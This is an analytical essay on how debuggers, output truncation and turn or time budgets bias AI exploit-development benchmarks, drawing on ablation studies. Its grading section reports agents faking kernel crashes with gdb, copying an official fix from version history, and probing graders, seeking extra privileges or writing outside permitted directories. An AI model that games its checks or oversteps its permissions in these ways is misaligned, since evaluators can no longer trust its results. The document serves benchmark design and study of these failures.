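Two thousand characters make about 25 full lines of text. At each breakpoint, pwndbg by default prints the registers, the next instructions, the top of the stack and the chain of function calls, which usually take up more than 25 lines. A plain memory dump in gdb shows 16 bytes on a line of about 54 characters, so the agent sees just under 600 bytes at a time. An AddressSanitizer report on V8 can also exceed the limit, because it may contain three stack traces full of long C++ names. The missing part could be the trace showing where the program freed the object.

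A capable agent can work around the truncation by saving the full output to a file and searching it, or by using gdb to print a single value. But the agent has to know what to look for, while a person looking at the whole screen may notice an odd value they had no reason to look for.

Short outputs help keep the agent's context, the text the model takes into account at each step, from filling up. In ExploitBench's main runs, the harness doesn't summarise or discard old material, so everything the agent has read stays in context. Three hundred outputs of 2,000 characters come to about 150,000 tokens (the fragments in which models process text), at four characters per token. Outputs ten times as long could come to 1.5 million tokens, which would overflow a context of a million.

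The 60-second limit affects how the agent can debug. A person may keep one debugger session open for hours, stopping the program and thinking between one pointer and the next. If an agent starts gdb interactively, gdb either quits because it gets no keyboard input or waits until the harness kills both it and the paused program.

The agent therefore has to write each debugging session in advance, as a script that starts d8, stops at a chosen place, prints some values and quits. To check anything else, it has to run d8 again and may not reach the same state, because V8's background compilation and garbage collection can differ between runs. K-REPRO, the kernel harness, avoids this problem by giving the agent a debugger that stays connected. An ExploitBench agent might be able to keep a session open by running gdb in the background and sending it commands through a file, if the harness lets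 background processes survive between commands.

### Rebuilding V8 on four cores

Compiling takes longer than most debugger commands. ExploitBench's containers already hold finished builds of V8, so after a change to one source file, the build system recompiles only that file and relinks the program, which may well take less than 60 seconds. Changing a header that hundreds of files use will take longer, as will removing the sandbox, which affects much of the engine.

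The build tool keeps the files it has finished, so the agent can repeat the command until the build is complete. But each repetition uses a turn, and the agent has to recognize that the first attempt ran out of time. If it attributes the failure to its own change, it may undo the change and go back to reading code.

ExploitGym doesn't provide a debug build of V8, so an agent that wants one has to compile it within the four cores and 8 GB of memory that Wang and colleagues allow. Google asks for at least 8 GB to build all of Chrome on Linux and strongly recommends more than 16 GB. V8 is only part of Chrome, so 8 GB is probably enough, although the agent may have to compile fewer files at once.

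If a complete build needs two hours of processor time, four cores would finish it in half an hour at best, which is a quarter of the agent's two-hour limit. A 32-core workstation would need about four minutes. The agent could read source code during the build, but a person with the workstation could try several builds with different instrumentation in one morning.

The four-core limit keeps the evaluation affordable. One type of machine that Wang and colleagues rented has 96 virtual processors, enough for 24 agents with four each. At two hours per task, it could run all 898 tasks in about three days. With 32 processors per agent, it would take 25 days. Supplying finished builds would be a cheaper way to save the agent's time than adding processors, but it would use more disk space, since each ExploitBench image takes up about 80 GB.

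A later change to ExploitGym makes the supplied tools more important. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the updated version keeps the environment offline and stops agents from installing packages during a run, to prevent cheating and sandbox escapes. Agents can therefore no longer download gdb. Wang and colleagues originally supplied no exploitation-specific tools, so unless the new images include a debugger, an agent has to work without one or write a crude one using Linux's process-tracing functions. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on this version, but the score doesn't show whether Astra had a debugger.

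### Turns, hours and tokens

ExploitBench allows 300 turns, whereas ExploitGym's main runs had a time limit. When OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, it removed the time limit but capped the number of tokens.

Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow. In their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro took almost four hours on average to earn its first flag for reaching the patched code, while GPT-5.5 took 20 minutes. Gemini also needed more turns, 144 against 62, but that explains only a small part of the difference. A few extremely slow runs probably raised Gemini's average time.

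In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, the number of model calls per task varied about eightfold between models, mostly because some models gave up early. Claude Opus 4.7 made 54 calls per task and GPT-5.4 made 444, but Opus 4.7 typically gave up after about 14 minutes. The average number of calls per minute varied only by a factor of 2.6, from 2.1 for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5. Slow responses can still greatly limit an individual model. GLM-5.1 used 118 of its 120 minutes on average, so nearly all its runs must have come close to the limit.

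Limiting agents by number of turns puts debugger use at a disadvantage. A model that thinks for a long time before each command gets more done in 300 turns than one that makes many quick checks, and debugging consists largely of quick checks. Lee and Brumley encourage agents to send several independent commands in one response. This helps with reading source files, but in a debugger the next command usually depends on the result of the last one.

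### GPT-5.5 with reminders and with Codex

Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in three set-ups. The main one uses a simple agent program that is the same for every model. The second adds automatic reminders, which they call adaptive coaching. If the agent goes 50 turns without calling the grader, a reminder tells it to submit what it has. After three quarters of the turns, another tells it to concentrate on the best result still within reach. If the agent stops early, it is asked to continue. The third set-up replaces the simple program with Codex, OpenAI's own command-line agent.

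The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag at a given stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran only in the first two arms.

| Set-up | Coverage | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | Control of execution | Code execution | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, main arm | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, reminders | 41 | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $67 |
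| GPT-5.5, Codex | 41 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main arm | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reminders | 29 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

The reminders gave GPT-5.5 no new tools or extra turns, yet it built engine primitives from nine more bugs. In the main arm it must have stopped too soon, wasted turns, or failed to submit work that would have earned credit. A failure to submit would be more a fault in the measurement than in the exploit development, and the totals don't show how often it happened.

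Codex did nearly as well as the reminders, at a fifth of the main arm's cost. Lee and Brumley describe its benefit as one extra flag on one bug, which is fair for code execution but omits the seven additional bugs with engine primitives. They credit Codex's prompts and context management, but its tools may also have helped. In Generality Labs' adaptation of the benchmark for Inspect, command-line agents keep their own shell and file tools, so the 2,000-character cut to tool output may not apply to them. If the original Codex runs worked the same way, GPT-5.5 could have seen more of its debugger's output.

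Gemini's results fell by half with reminders, and Lee and Brumley conclude that the coaching hurt it. But they also report about three times as many failures of Gemini's programming interface, which ended runs early. These failures seem more likely to explain much of the drop. The number of bugs on which Gemini reached the patched code fell from 40 to 29, but an agent can often reach that code by running the test included in the patch, and a reminder could hardly make this harder. The average run also became cheaper, which fits with many runs ending early. By default, the Generality Labs version reports such failures as errors instead of scoring them as a lack of ability.

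Differences of one or two bugs mean little in any of these comparisons. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 bugs without reminders and 16 with them, but Cheng and colleagues count 21 different bugs in total, so only 13 were exploited both with and without reminders.

### Whether the public models ran out of turns

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models failed because they could not reason well enough to escape the V8 sandbox, not because they were limited to 300 turns. One of their reasons is that Mythos Preview succeeded under the same limit. This shows that 300 turns can be enough for a stronger model, but a weaker one might still succeed if given 1,000.

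Lee and Brumley's better evidence is that the public models' failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. If turns had been the main obstacle, most of those runs should have ended at the limit. But unused turns don't prove that a model had nothing left to try, because some models stop early. Lee and Brumley added the reminders for that reason.

They also write that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, and see this as a sign of a reasoning limit. Such steep growth would be at least as consistent with a shortage of turns. The tenfold growth also doesn't match their account of Mythos Preview's successful runs, which reached engine primitives by about turn 40 and code execution by turn 200.

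In the runs where Mythos Preview built a general primitive, it built the first one at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67. That average is so close to the turn limit that some runs that would have succeeded at turn 320 or 350 were probably cut off. The limit may therefore have lowered the strongest model's score, even if it made little difference to models that never came close to escaping the sandbox.

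OpenAI's later results show that such limits can affect public models' scores too. On its set of 20 recent V8 bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the turn limit, which a paying customer would not face. However, the difference is little more than one additional success per pass through the set, and OpenAI may have relaxed other limits at the same time.

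A higher limit can also change how models compare. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI, Sol's lead over the other models in an ExploitBench comparison narrowed when the turn limit rose from 300 to 600.

Lee and Brumley are probably right that a few hundred more turns would not have let May's public models escape the sandbox regularly, since GPT-5.5 gained many engine primitives from the reminders but no general ones. But their main arm underestimated how well GPT-5.5 could work inside the sandbox. The result for Sol suggests that evaluators should repeat the budget test for each new model.

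### Six-hour runs and weeks of human work

ExploitGym gives clearer evidence on time. Wang and colleagues raised the limit from two hours per task to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau. Because extra time helped the stronger model more, a short test can hide much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

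The published overlaps between models give a rough idea of the gain. All the models together solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs. The six-hour runs solved another 49, bringing the total to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved nearly all of those 49, given how early Opus 4.6 stopped improving. Some of the 49 may have come from having a second attempt rather than the extra time, because a repeat two-hour run would also have solved a few new tasks.

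Human exploit developers have usually had far longer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, covers more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about. The median time from finding the vulnerability to having a working exploit was 22 days. Those exploits date from 2002 to 2016, before V8 had its heap sandbox, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a person would need to exploit today's Chrome.

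An agent can also read far more code and write far more scripts in two hours than a person can. In its successful attack on the Maglev bug, GPT-5.4 ran a shell command about every ten seconds. But compiling V8, booting a virtual machine or repeating a race a thousand times takes an agent as long as it takes a person with the same computer. A short time limit therefore most restricts work that depends on running tools, and an agent short of time will tend to replace that work with reading and reasoning, which it can do quickly.

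OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions in its own expert-supervised tests of Astra. Astra had source code, finished builds, debuggers, disassemblers and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but gave no technical advice. Astra found and exploited new bugs in an operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Its first successful browser attack took 29 hours, which would be more than 1,800 hours of agent time if all 64 subagents worked throughout.

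## Experiments that add or remove a debugger

OpenAI gave Astra many aids at once, so the results don't show which ones Astra needed. Researchers can find out with an ablation, in which they remove one component, keep the rest and compare the results. The most useful ablation here would take away an agent's debugger and count the primitives and working exploits it could still build. A brief literature search found no such experiment, but researchers have added and removed debuggers in related tasks, from crashing the Linux kernel to fixing short Python programs.

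### Crashing the kernel without gdb

The closest of these experiments uses K-REPRO, the system in which agents try to trigger 100 known kernel bugs. Pu and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time and reran both models on all the bugs. The table shows how many bugs each model reproduced.

| Removed | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high setting | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 47 |
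| gdb | 55 | 47 |
| General advice in the prompt | 50 | 46 |
| Command-line utilities | 46 | 50 |
| Commit messages | 39 | 36 |

Taking gdb away made almost no difference. The agents were also told not to install another debugger, and their logs show that they didn't. A few tried the kernel's own tracing features instead, but these weren't available in the test kernels, so the agents worked without any view of the running kernel comparable to gdb's. Outcomes vary so much between identical runs that a true loss of about five bugs could have gone unnoticed, but a large loss is unlikely.

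The shorter prompt left out advice such as forming hypotheses and checking them. With the shorter prompt, the stronger model set breakpoints for 21 bugs instead of 62, and the other model for nine instead of 60. The stronger model had six fewer successes and the other had one fewer, which could be chance. Much of the agents' gdb use therefore seems to have come from the prompt rather than from a need for the debugger.

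The utilities included `nft` and `tc`, which configure the kernel's packet filtering and traffic control. Pu and colleagues judge neither change in the table statistically significant, though a test on 100 bugs would often miss a real drop of ten successes. The agents adapted to the removal, after which only two of the stronger model's 46 successful programs used command-line utilities, compared with 31 of 56 before. For one bug, the agent had first sent the kernel a badly formed message from C, then avoided the problem by using `nft`. Without `nft`, it read the kernel function that receives such messages, found its mistake and triggered the bug from C alone.

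Only the commit messages, in which developers explain their patches, made a clear difference. The stronger model reproduced 23 bugs only when it had the message and six only when it didn't. Between two rounds run under identical conditions, 11 bugs were reproduced only in one round and seven only in the other, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger gap. Only eight messages described how to trigger the bug. Another 79 acknowledged a problem without giving steps, yet the stronger model still lost 15 successes when these were removed.

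Pu and colleagues conclude that success depends little on the available tools and heavily on the commit message. That is a fair conclusion about gdb and about triggering bugs, but every variation kept KASAN, so the agents still got its reports on memory errors. In the Naptime experiments of 2024, AddressSanitizer accounted for most of the single-attempt gain. K-REPRO may therefore have kept the tool that helps most in causing a crash. Its agents also stopped at the crash, before the stages in which an exploit developer has to know what lies next to the damaged object.

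### Patching 200 memory-safety bugs

Someone patching a memory bug starts with much the same material as someone exploiting it: source code, a crashing input and a sanitizer report. In *Debugharness*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 to patch 200 real vulnerabilities in 29 C and C++ projects. A patch counted if the program compiled, no longer crashed on the supplied input and passed its tests.

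The agent patched 154 bugs (77.0%) with no debugger, 164 (82.0%) with gdb alone, and 179 (89.5%) with gdb, the heap viewer pwndbg and the recorder rr. The gain of ten bugs from plain gdb could be chance, but the gain of 25 from the full set very likely is not. K-REPRO's agents had plain gdb, so the two experiments agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Most of the measured benefit came from rr, which can run a recording backwards, and pwndbg, which shows the heap as a list of blocks.

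One bug in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, shows why those abilities help. The interpreter deleted a method but left a copy in a cache, then crashed much later when it called the stale copy. The crash report lists only the functions running at the time of the crash, so it omits the function with the mistake, which had finished long before. An agent that only reads code has little reason to look at that function. With the debugger, Sun and colleagues' agent noticed that the called method was out of date, watched the cached value and traced it back to the deletion.

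The benefit also varied with the type of bug. When Sun and colleagues removed debugging features, the repair rate fell from 86.7% to 70.6% for heap use-after-free bugs and from 90.8% to 70.8% for null pointer bugs. It fell less for heap overflows, from 92.9% to 84.7%, and barely fell for stack overflows, presumably because the sanitizer report already points close to the mistake.

Debuggers occasionally hindered the agent, which patched five bugs only when it had no debugger. Sun and colleagues traced most of these cases to compiler optimisation, which had made the debugging information wrong or incomplete. The faulty information apparently misled the agent.

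The version without a debugger had to rely on static information, so it apparently couldn't add print statements and rerun the program, as an agent with a command line could. The 12.5-point difference therefore measures the benefit of a debugger over having almost no view of the running program. The prompt may have mattered even more than the debugger. Even without a debugger, the system beat PatchAgent, an earlier tool that used the same model and patched 57.5% of a sample of 80 of these bugs. Sun and colleagues credit the specific advice their system gives for each type of bug, although the 80 sampled bugs may have been harder than the full set.

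### Fixing Python and Java programs

Most other experiments use ordinary software bugs in languages that protect against memory corruption. They provide less evidence about exploits, but some are larger and better controlled.

*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) separated the effect of a debugger from that of a command-line shell. It ran two open-weight models three times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. One group of agents had a shell. A second had Python's debugger, pdb, and a restricted way to run scripts for setting it up, but no shell. A third had both.

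| Model | Shell | Debugger instead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Agents that lost the shell did much worse, and those that gained a debugger did about as well as before. The two interfaces also did not suit different bugs. In any pair of runs, agents with the debugger solved some tasks that agents with the shell missed, but agents in a second shell run also solved some tasks that the first had missed. Two shell runs together solved 62.7% of the tasks with Nemotron and 64.7% with GPT-OSS, while one shell run and one debugger run together solved about 60% with either model.

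The agents with only a debugger had done far better in a pilot, at 57.0% for Nemotron and 52.2% for GPT-OSS. Magnuson and colleagues attribute much of the pilot's apparent results to chance. But the later repeat runs varied by only a point or two, so chance can hardly explain falls of 7 and 12 points. A change in the set-up seems more likely, which would mean that the debugger's apparent value depends heavily on other details of the set-up.

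Garg and Huang (2026) found the same for Java in *Debug2Fix*. They tested three models on 186 bugs, first without a debugger and then with one set up in different ways. In the second row of the table, the agent could use the debugger's commands directly. In the third, it sent questions to a subagent, a second copy of the model that ran the debugger and reported back. In the last, it couldn't edit any code until it had asked the subagent at least once.

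| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Direct debugger commands | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent, with edits locked until first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Sonnet solved about 21 fewer bugs with the debugger available (second row), but bad debugging sessions probably didn't cause the drop. The agents apparently opened the debugger on only 17 bugs and solved 14 of them, compared with 11 of the same 17 without it. The extra commands may have distracted the model on the other bugs, or the drop may be bad luck in a single run.

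The gains in the last row are large, but they don't come from the debugger alone. The subagent added 26 to 45 steps per bug on average, and the lock made the agent investigate before it changed anything. Garg and Huang didn't test a subagent that used print statements under the same lock. In Magnuson and colleagues' pilot on Python, a similar subagent did worse than a plain shell with both models, again in single runs.

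*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (October 2026) tested the newest models. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues planted 610 one-line mistakes in short solutions to programming puzzles, made 3,022 rewritten versions of the faulty programs, and asked the models to identify the wrong line. OpenAI's Sol 6.1 found 99.9% of the mistakes in the rewritten programs just by reading the code, which left almost no room for a debugger to help. When the prompt encouraged debugging, OpenAI's smaller Luna 6 improved from 96.7% to 98.8% and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 from 97.9% to 99.2%, but that prompt also increased token use 15- to 27-fold.

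When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a short test script instead, and Luna usually ran nothing. Luna and Qwen still got most or all of the improvement. However, these programs were typically about ten to 20 lines long before the rewriting and came with an exact description of what they should do, whereas a browser engine is much longer and has no such description.

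### Print statements and rebuilding

An agent with a shell can look inside a program without a debugger by adding a line that prints a variable, rerunning the program and reading the output. Python needs no separate compilation, so each attempt may take only seconds. A debugger then mostly gives the agent information it could already get, which would explain why Magnuson and colleagues saw so little benefit from adding one.

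depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes a similar preference in C and C++. depthfirst sells an AI security product, and it built an agent for CyberGym, the benchmark that asks for an input that crashes a known vulnerable program. Its engineers tried gdb and found it too unwieldy for a model to use reliably. They got better results by letting the agent insert debug messages into the source code and recompile.

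On 50 practice tasks, a GPT-5 agent that knew how the test worked solved about 38%. Letting it add messages and recompile raised this to 41%, a gain of one or two tasks, but the agent often ignored the option and kept submitting guesses. When depthfirst had a separate agent add the messages in advance, the score rose to 48%, though the extra agent may have contributed as much to that gain as the messages did. depthfirst gives no score for gdb, so this is a vendor's account of what worked in practice, not a measured comparison. *TraceCoder* (2026) reports a similar result for an academic system, whose accuracy dropped markedly when its designers removed the agent that inserts such messages.

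Print statements are a poorer substitute for a debugger in the programs that interest exploit developers than in Python programs. Each print statement added to V8 or the kernel requires another build, which can take minutes or use up one of the agent's limited turns. The Python results therefore probably understate how much a debugger would help in V8 or the kernel.

Rebuilding a program, like making a debug build, can also change where it keeps its data. Someone looking for the cause of a crash can usually ignore this, but an exploit that relies on two objects being next to each other may work only on the rebuilt copy. A debugger can show the release build's memory without recompiling it. Rebuilding should therefore work best as a substitute for a debugger in the early stages, which are the stages these experiments cover.

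K-REPRO needs a different explanation, because its agents found no replacement for gdb. They had used gdb mainly to confirm what they had read in the source, so reading the code could substitute for inspecting the running program.

### Debuggers designed for people

gdb assumes that someone is sitting at a keyboard. It waits for commands, remembers where the program stopped and prints long tables for a person to scan. An agent that loses track of the program's state can easily send a command that no longer makes sense. Daxerer and colleagues cite InspectCoder, a repair system whose software keeps track of the debugger's state for the model. It repaired 67.9% of its test programs. When the model had to operate pdb directly, that fell to 25.7%.

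Agents can also have trouble starting a debugging session. Garg and Huang first gave their agents separate commands for building the program, launching it and attaching the debugger, and the agents often ran into timeouts. Combining these steps into one command solved most of this problem, but in 18 of 50 failures that they examined later, the debugging session never started properly.

Developers of security agents began building such interfaces in 2024. One was the debugger tool in Google's Naptime. Glazunov and Brand tested it together with Naptime's other tools, so nobody can tell from their scores how much the debugger contributed. Naptime then became Big Sleep, which found an exploitable memory bug in the widely used database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the bug in early October to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day.

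EnIGMA, another agent from 2024, let its model use gdb and other command-line programs through what its developers call interactive agent tools. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) mentions it as an early example and argues that agents now need debuggers that summarise a program's state instead of printing it raw. Sun and colleagues' system already does some of this. When gdb returns a large block of memory, the model can write a script to count the corrupted blocks, for example, and read only the script's output.

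Few current exploit benchmarks ensure that agents can use a debugger properly. In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, for example, the limits on each command's time and output also apply to gdb. If removing gdb from that harness did not change the results, it might only mean that the agents had never been able to use it properly.

### Practice with debuggers

A model may also ignore a good debugger because it has had little practice with one. AI developers train coding models largely on shells, scripts and test results. Magnuson and colleagues note that Nemotron's training drew on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they used, so the model may have been especially good at solving those tasks with a shell.

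SWE-PDB, a 2026 experiment, gave models access to pdb, but at first they rarely used it to inspect the running program. After training with the debugger, they used it more effectively and fixed more bugs. Removing the debugger from a model that hasn't been trained to use it can therefore make no difference, even if a few weeks of training would change that result.

The same model may use a debugger much more in one programming language than in another. In Garg and Huang's tests without the edit lock, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consulted the debugging subagent on 70.4% of the Java bugs but only 8.1% of the Python ones. They suspect the model was confident it could fix Python code without help. Its Python score rose only from 39.6% to 40.4%, while GPT-5 consulted the subagent on 61.4% of the tasks and improved from 31.2% to 36.2%.

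Better models use a debugger more effectively but also need it less. Daxerer and colleagues report that in *debug-gym* (2025), an environment for testing debugging agents, access to the debugger pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of newer reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also cite a 2026 experiment on deliberately obscured puzzle programs, in which optional debugging tools raised Qwen 3.6's score from 78.0% to 94.8% but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

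GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on those puzzles, so its result doesn't show that strong models can do without a debugger on harder work. Astra, for example, scored only 39.0% on OpenAI's test of recent V8 bugs, so better aids could still help there.

### Hidden state and working exploits

A few experiments count working exploits but vary something other than the debugger. For their 2026 poster *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama gave agents 28 challenges from hacking competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 11, and Codex with GPT-5.3 solved 16.

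The agents usually found the bug, identifying it in 27 and 26 of the challenges, but they often failed to leak the memory address they needed to get past ASLR. Claude Code leaked an address in only four of its 17 failures, and Codex in two of its 12. The type of vulnerability seemed to matter less, and Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is state inside the running program that the agent doesn't see.

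In one challenge, triggering the bug also overwrote the allocator's list of free blocks with encrypted data. Claude Code triggered the bug, but everything it then tried on the heap failed, and it kept repeating the same approach without recognising the cause. A person looking at the heap in pwndbg would probably have noticed the damaged list. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore suggest giving agents better access to a debugger, though they didn't test whether it would help.

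A debugger would probably help less with the other common failure, in which agents tried to go straight from the bug to running code. In one challenge, for example, Codex gained control of a function pointer before it had leaked any address, so it had no valid address to put in the pointer. It then had to redesign the exploit and ran out of time. A debugger could have shown only the result of this planning mistake.

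Fujiwara and colleagues tried two other kinds of help on the unsolved challenges. Doubling the time limit raised the total solved to 16 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex, although some of the new solutions may have come just from trying again. On eight of the hardest challenges, they gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts but no new tool, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%.

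*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a similar test, in which a team of agents tried to reproduce 15 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities by rebuilding the vulnerable software and writing an exploit for each. When the agents had to work in a single pass, without feedback from failed attempts, their reproduction rate fell by 67%. The sample is small, and the feedback didn't have to come from a debugger. Both experiments suggest that agents writing exploits depend heavily on learning why an attempt failed, but they don't show how much gdb would add to error messages and logs.

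An evaluator could answer that fairly cheaply with ExploitBench, because its grader records primitives as well as complete exploits. They could remove gdb and pwndbg, keep the sanitizer builds and rerun the same 41 bugs. GPT-5.5 would be a suitable model because it built primitives on about half the bugs with Codex, which leaves room for its score to rise or fall. Lee and Brumley paid roughly $10 per run for that set-up, so three runs on every bug would cost about $1,200 for each version of the harness.

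## How the choice of tools biases a capability estimate

That experiment would show how much two debuggers help GPT-5.5 in one harness. People who use exploit scores usually want a broader estimate of how often a model would succeed for someone who had prepared its tools well and was attacking software as people run it in practice. A measured score can be higher or lower than that rate.

### Two errors in one score

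A success rate S(*m*, *t*, *b*, *g*) depends on at least four things: the model *m*, the tools *t* it can use, the budget *b* (time, turns and money), and the graded target *g*. A claim that gives only the model and its score leaves out the other three. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls such a claim "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

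Suppose evaluators want the rate with reference tools T, budget B and target G, but measure it with t, b and g. They can split the error by changing the tools and budget first and the target afterwards:

```
S(m,t,b,g) − S(m,T,B,G)  =  [S(m,t,b,g) − S(m,T,B,g)]    tool part
                          +  [S(m,T,B,g) − S(m,T,B,G)]    target part
```

The tool part of the bias is usually negative, because an agent with fewer aids or less time tends to do worse. It becomes positive if the harness supplies more than the reference user would have. For example, ExploitBench gives agents a grader that reports which primitives they have demonstrated, while an attacker would have to write one herself.

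The target part is positive if the evaluators weakened the graded target, as in ExploitGym's main runs. It can also be negative, because a grader can reject exploits that would be useful in a real attack. Lee and Brumley credit a primitive only if the script works in all three randomised rounds, so an exploit that works two times in three may earn nothing, even though an attacker with many potential victims could do a lot of damage with it. Their test for code execution also rejects exploits that finish on one of V8's worker threads.

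The two parts can cancel. The percentages in this table are invented:

| | Weakened target | Target as users run it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tools | 30% (measured) | 10% |
| Good tools | 55% | 30% (wanted) |

The evaluators report 30%, which is right, but only because a tool part of −25 points offsets a target part of +25. If they notice the poor tools and fix only those, they will report 55%. If they restore only the mitigations, they will report 10%. Either correction makes the number worse. (Changing the target first would split the error into +20 and −20, because in this example good tools help more on the weakened target.)

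The errors are also unlikely to cancel for the next model. Suppose that model gets past mitigations much more easily and would reach 60% on protected software with good tools, but scores 45% in the unchanged harness. The evaluators would measure a gain of 15 points when the real gain is 30.

### When an aid reaches the graded run

A development aid can also raise the score directly if the agent still has it when the harness checks whether the exploit works. Agents in K-REPRO used gdb to fake four kernel crashes, which Pu and colleagues caught and counted as failures. Counting them as successes could have raised the stronger model's score from 56% to as much as 60%. Removing gdb would then have seemed to lower the score by up to five bugs instead of one, and readers would have overestimated how much the debugger legitimately helps.

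A tool can also bias an estimate by leaking the answer. In an early run of their comparison on Python bugs, Magnuson and colleagues discovered that an agent with a shell had found the official fix in the project's version history and applied it. Agents limited to a debugger could not do this. The researchers then removed the later history from every workspace and restricted the `git` command. Had they missed the leak, it would have inflated the shell's lead over the debugger.

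Each extra tool gives the agent another possible route to the answer, so a harness with more tools must separate development from grading more strictly. Lee and Brumley audited 615 ExploitBench runs and found 19 serious cases of agents trying to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and two of agents trying to write outside their permitted directory, though none of these attempts earned any credit.

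### Small losses over five stages

An exploit works only if several steps succeed in a row, so small drops in the success rate at each step compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the bug, build a primitive inside a sandbox, escape the sandbox and run its own code. With good tools, it passes each stage it reaches 90% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If poor tools lower the rate at each stage to 80%, the overall rate falls to 33%. A 10-point drop at each stage therefore lowers the overall rate by 26 points, which eliminates nearly half of the working exploits.

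A benchmark that stops at the crash would show a smaller effect because it covers only the first two stages, where the combined success rate falls from 0.81 to 0.64. The loss is also smaller if the missing aid matters at only one stage, since four stages at 0.9 and one at 0.8 give a combined success rate of 0.52.

Models rarely succeed at every stage of an exploit at the same rate. Mythos Preview's weakest stage on ExploitBench was escaping the sandbox, which it managed on 21 of 35 bugs, or 60%. If a better tool raised that rate to 80% and the other rates stayed the same, the model would have about 24 complete exploits instead of 18. A tool that let it trigger every bug would raise the total to only about 20.

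Both estimates are probably too high. They assume that bugs the model gets past one stage only with the tool are no harder at the next stage than the other bugs that reach it. The model already had trouble with those bugs once, and it may well have trouble with them again.

### What an agent can rebuild

In the five-stage example, the agent worked with the poor tools it was given. A capable agent might write a replacement, such as a script that lists the heap's free blocks. Suppose this takes 60 of its 300 turns and restores the 90% pass rate at every stage. That leaves 240 turns for the exploit. If 85% of the runs that would succeed in 300 turns need no more than 240, the agent succeeds in 0.59 × 0.85, or 0.50, of its attempts.

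An agent that writes the script only half the time would average 0.41. One that always writes it and has twice as many turns would lose almost nothing. The same missing aid can therefore lower the score by 26 points, 18, nine or close to none, depending on how often the agent writes the script and how many turns it has. The tool part of the error therefore has to include the turn budget.

Extra turns help only if the agent keeps working. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns on ExploitBench. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, usually to say that it has finished or is stuck. More than 90% of both models' runs ended this way.

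The researchers then changed only what happened after such a reply. The table shows MiMo's results on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited. The score is the share of the 16 flags that MiMo earned, averaged across three runs.

| What happens when the model tries to stop | Score |
|---|---|
| The run ends | 32.4% |
| The harness asks it to continue, and it summarises its work when its context fills up | 53.3% |
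| As above, but it also summarises and restarts after repeated attempts to stop, and has to record "impossible" as "unproven" | 67.0% |

MiMo's score doubled even though its debuggers and turn limit stayed the same. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on these bugs with reminders and only 300 turns, so a ranking of the two models would depend on which of MiMo's three scores one used.

The rule about "impossible" addresses a problem that Kang and colleagues noticed in the summaries. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs with the simpler kind of summary, at least one summary described some capability as out of reach. The model later achieved that capability in 10.6% of cases, compared with 21.8% in similar runs without such a judgement. Some of the runs with the judgement were probably going badly anyway, but the later successes show that it was sometimes wrong.

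This weakens Lee and Brumley's argument that unused turns were evidence of a limit in the public models' reasoning. MiMo and DeepSeek also left most of their turns unused, and both got further when the harness made them continue. But their progress slowed. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200, and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

### What an experiment on 100 tasks can detect

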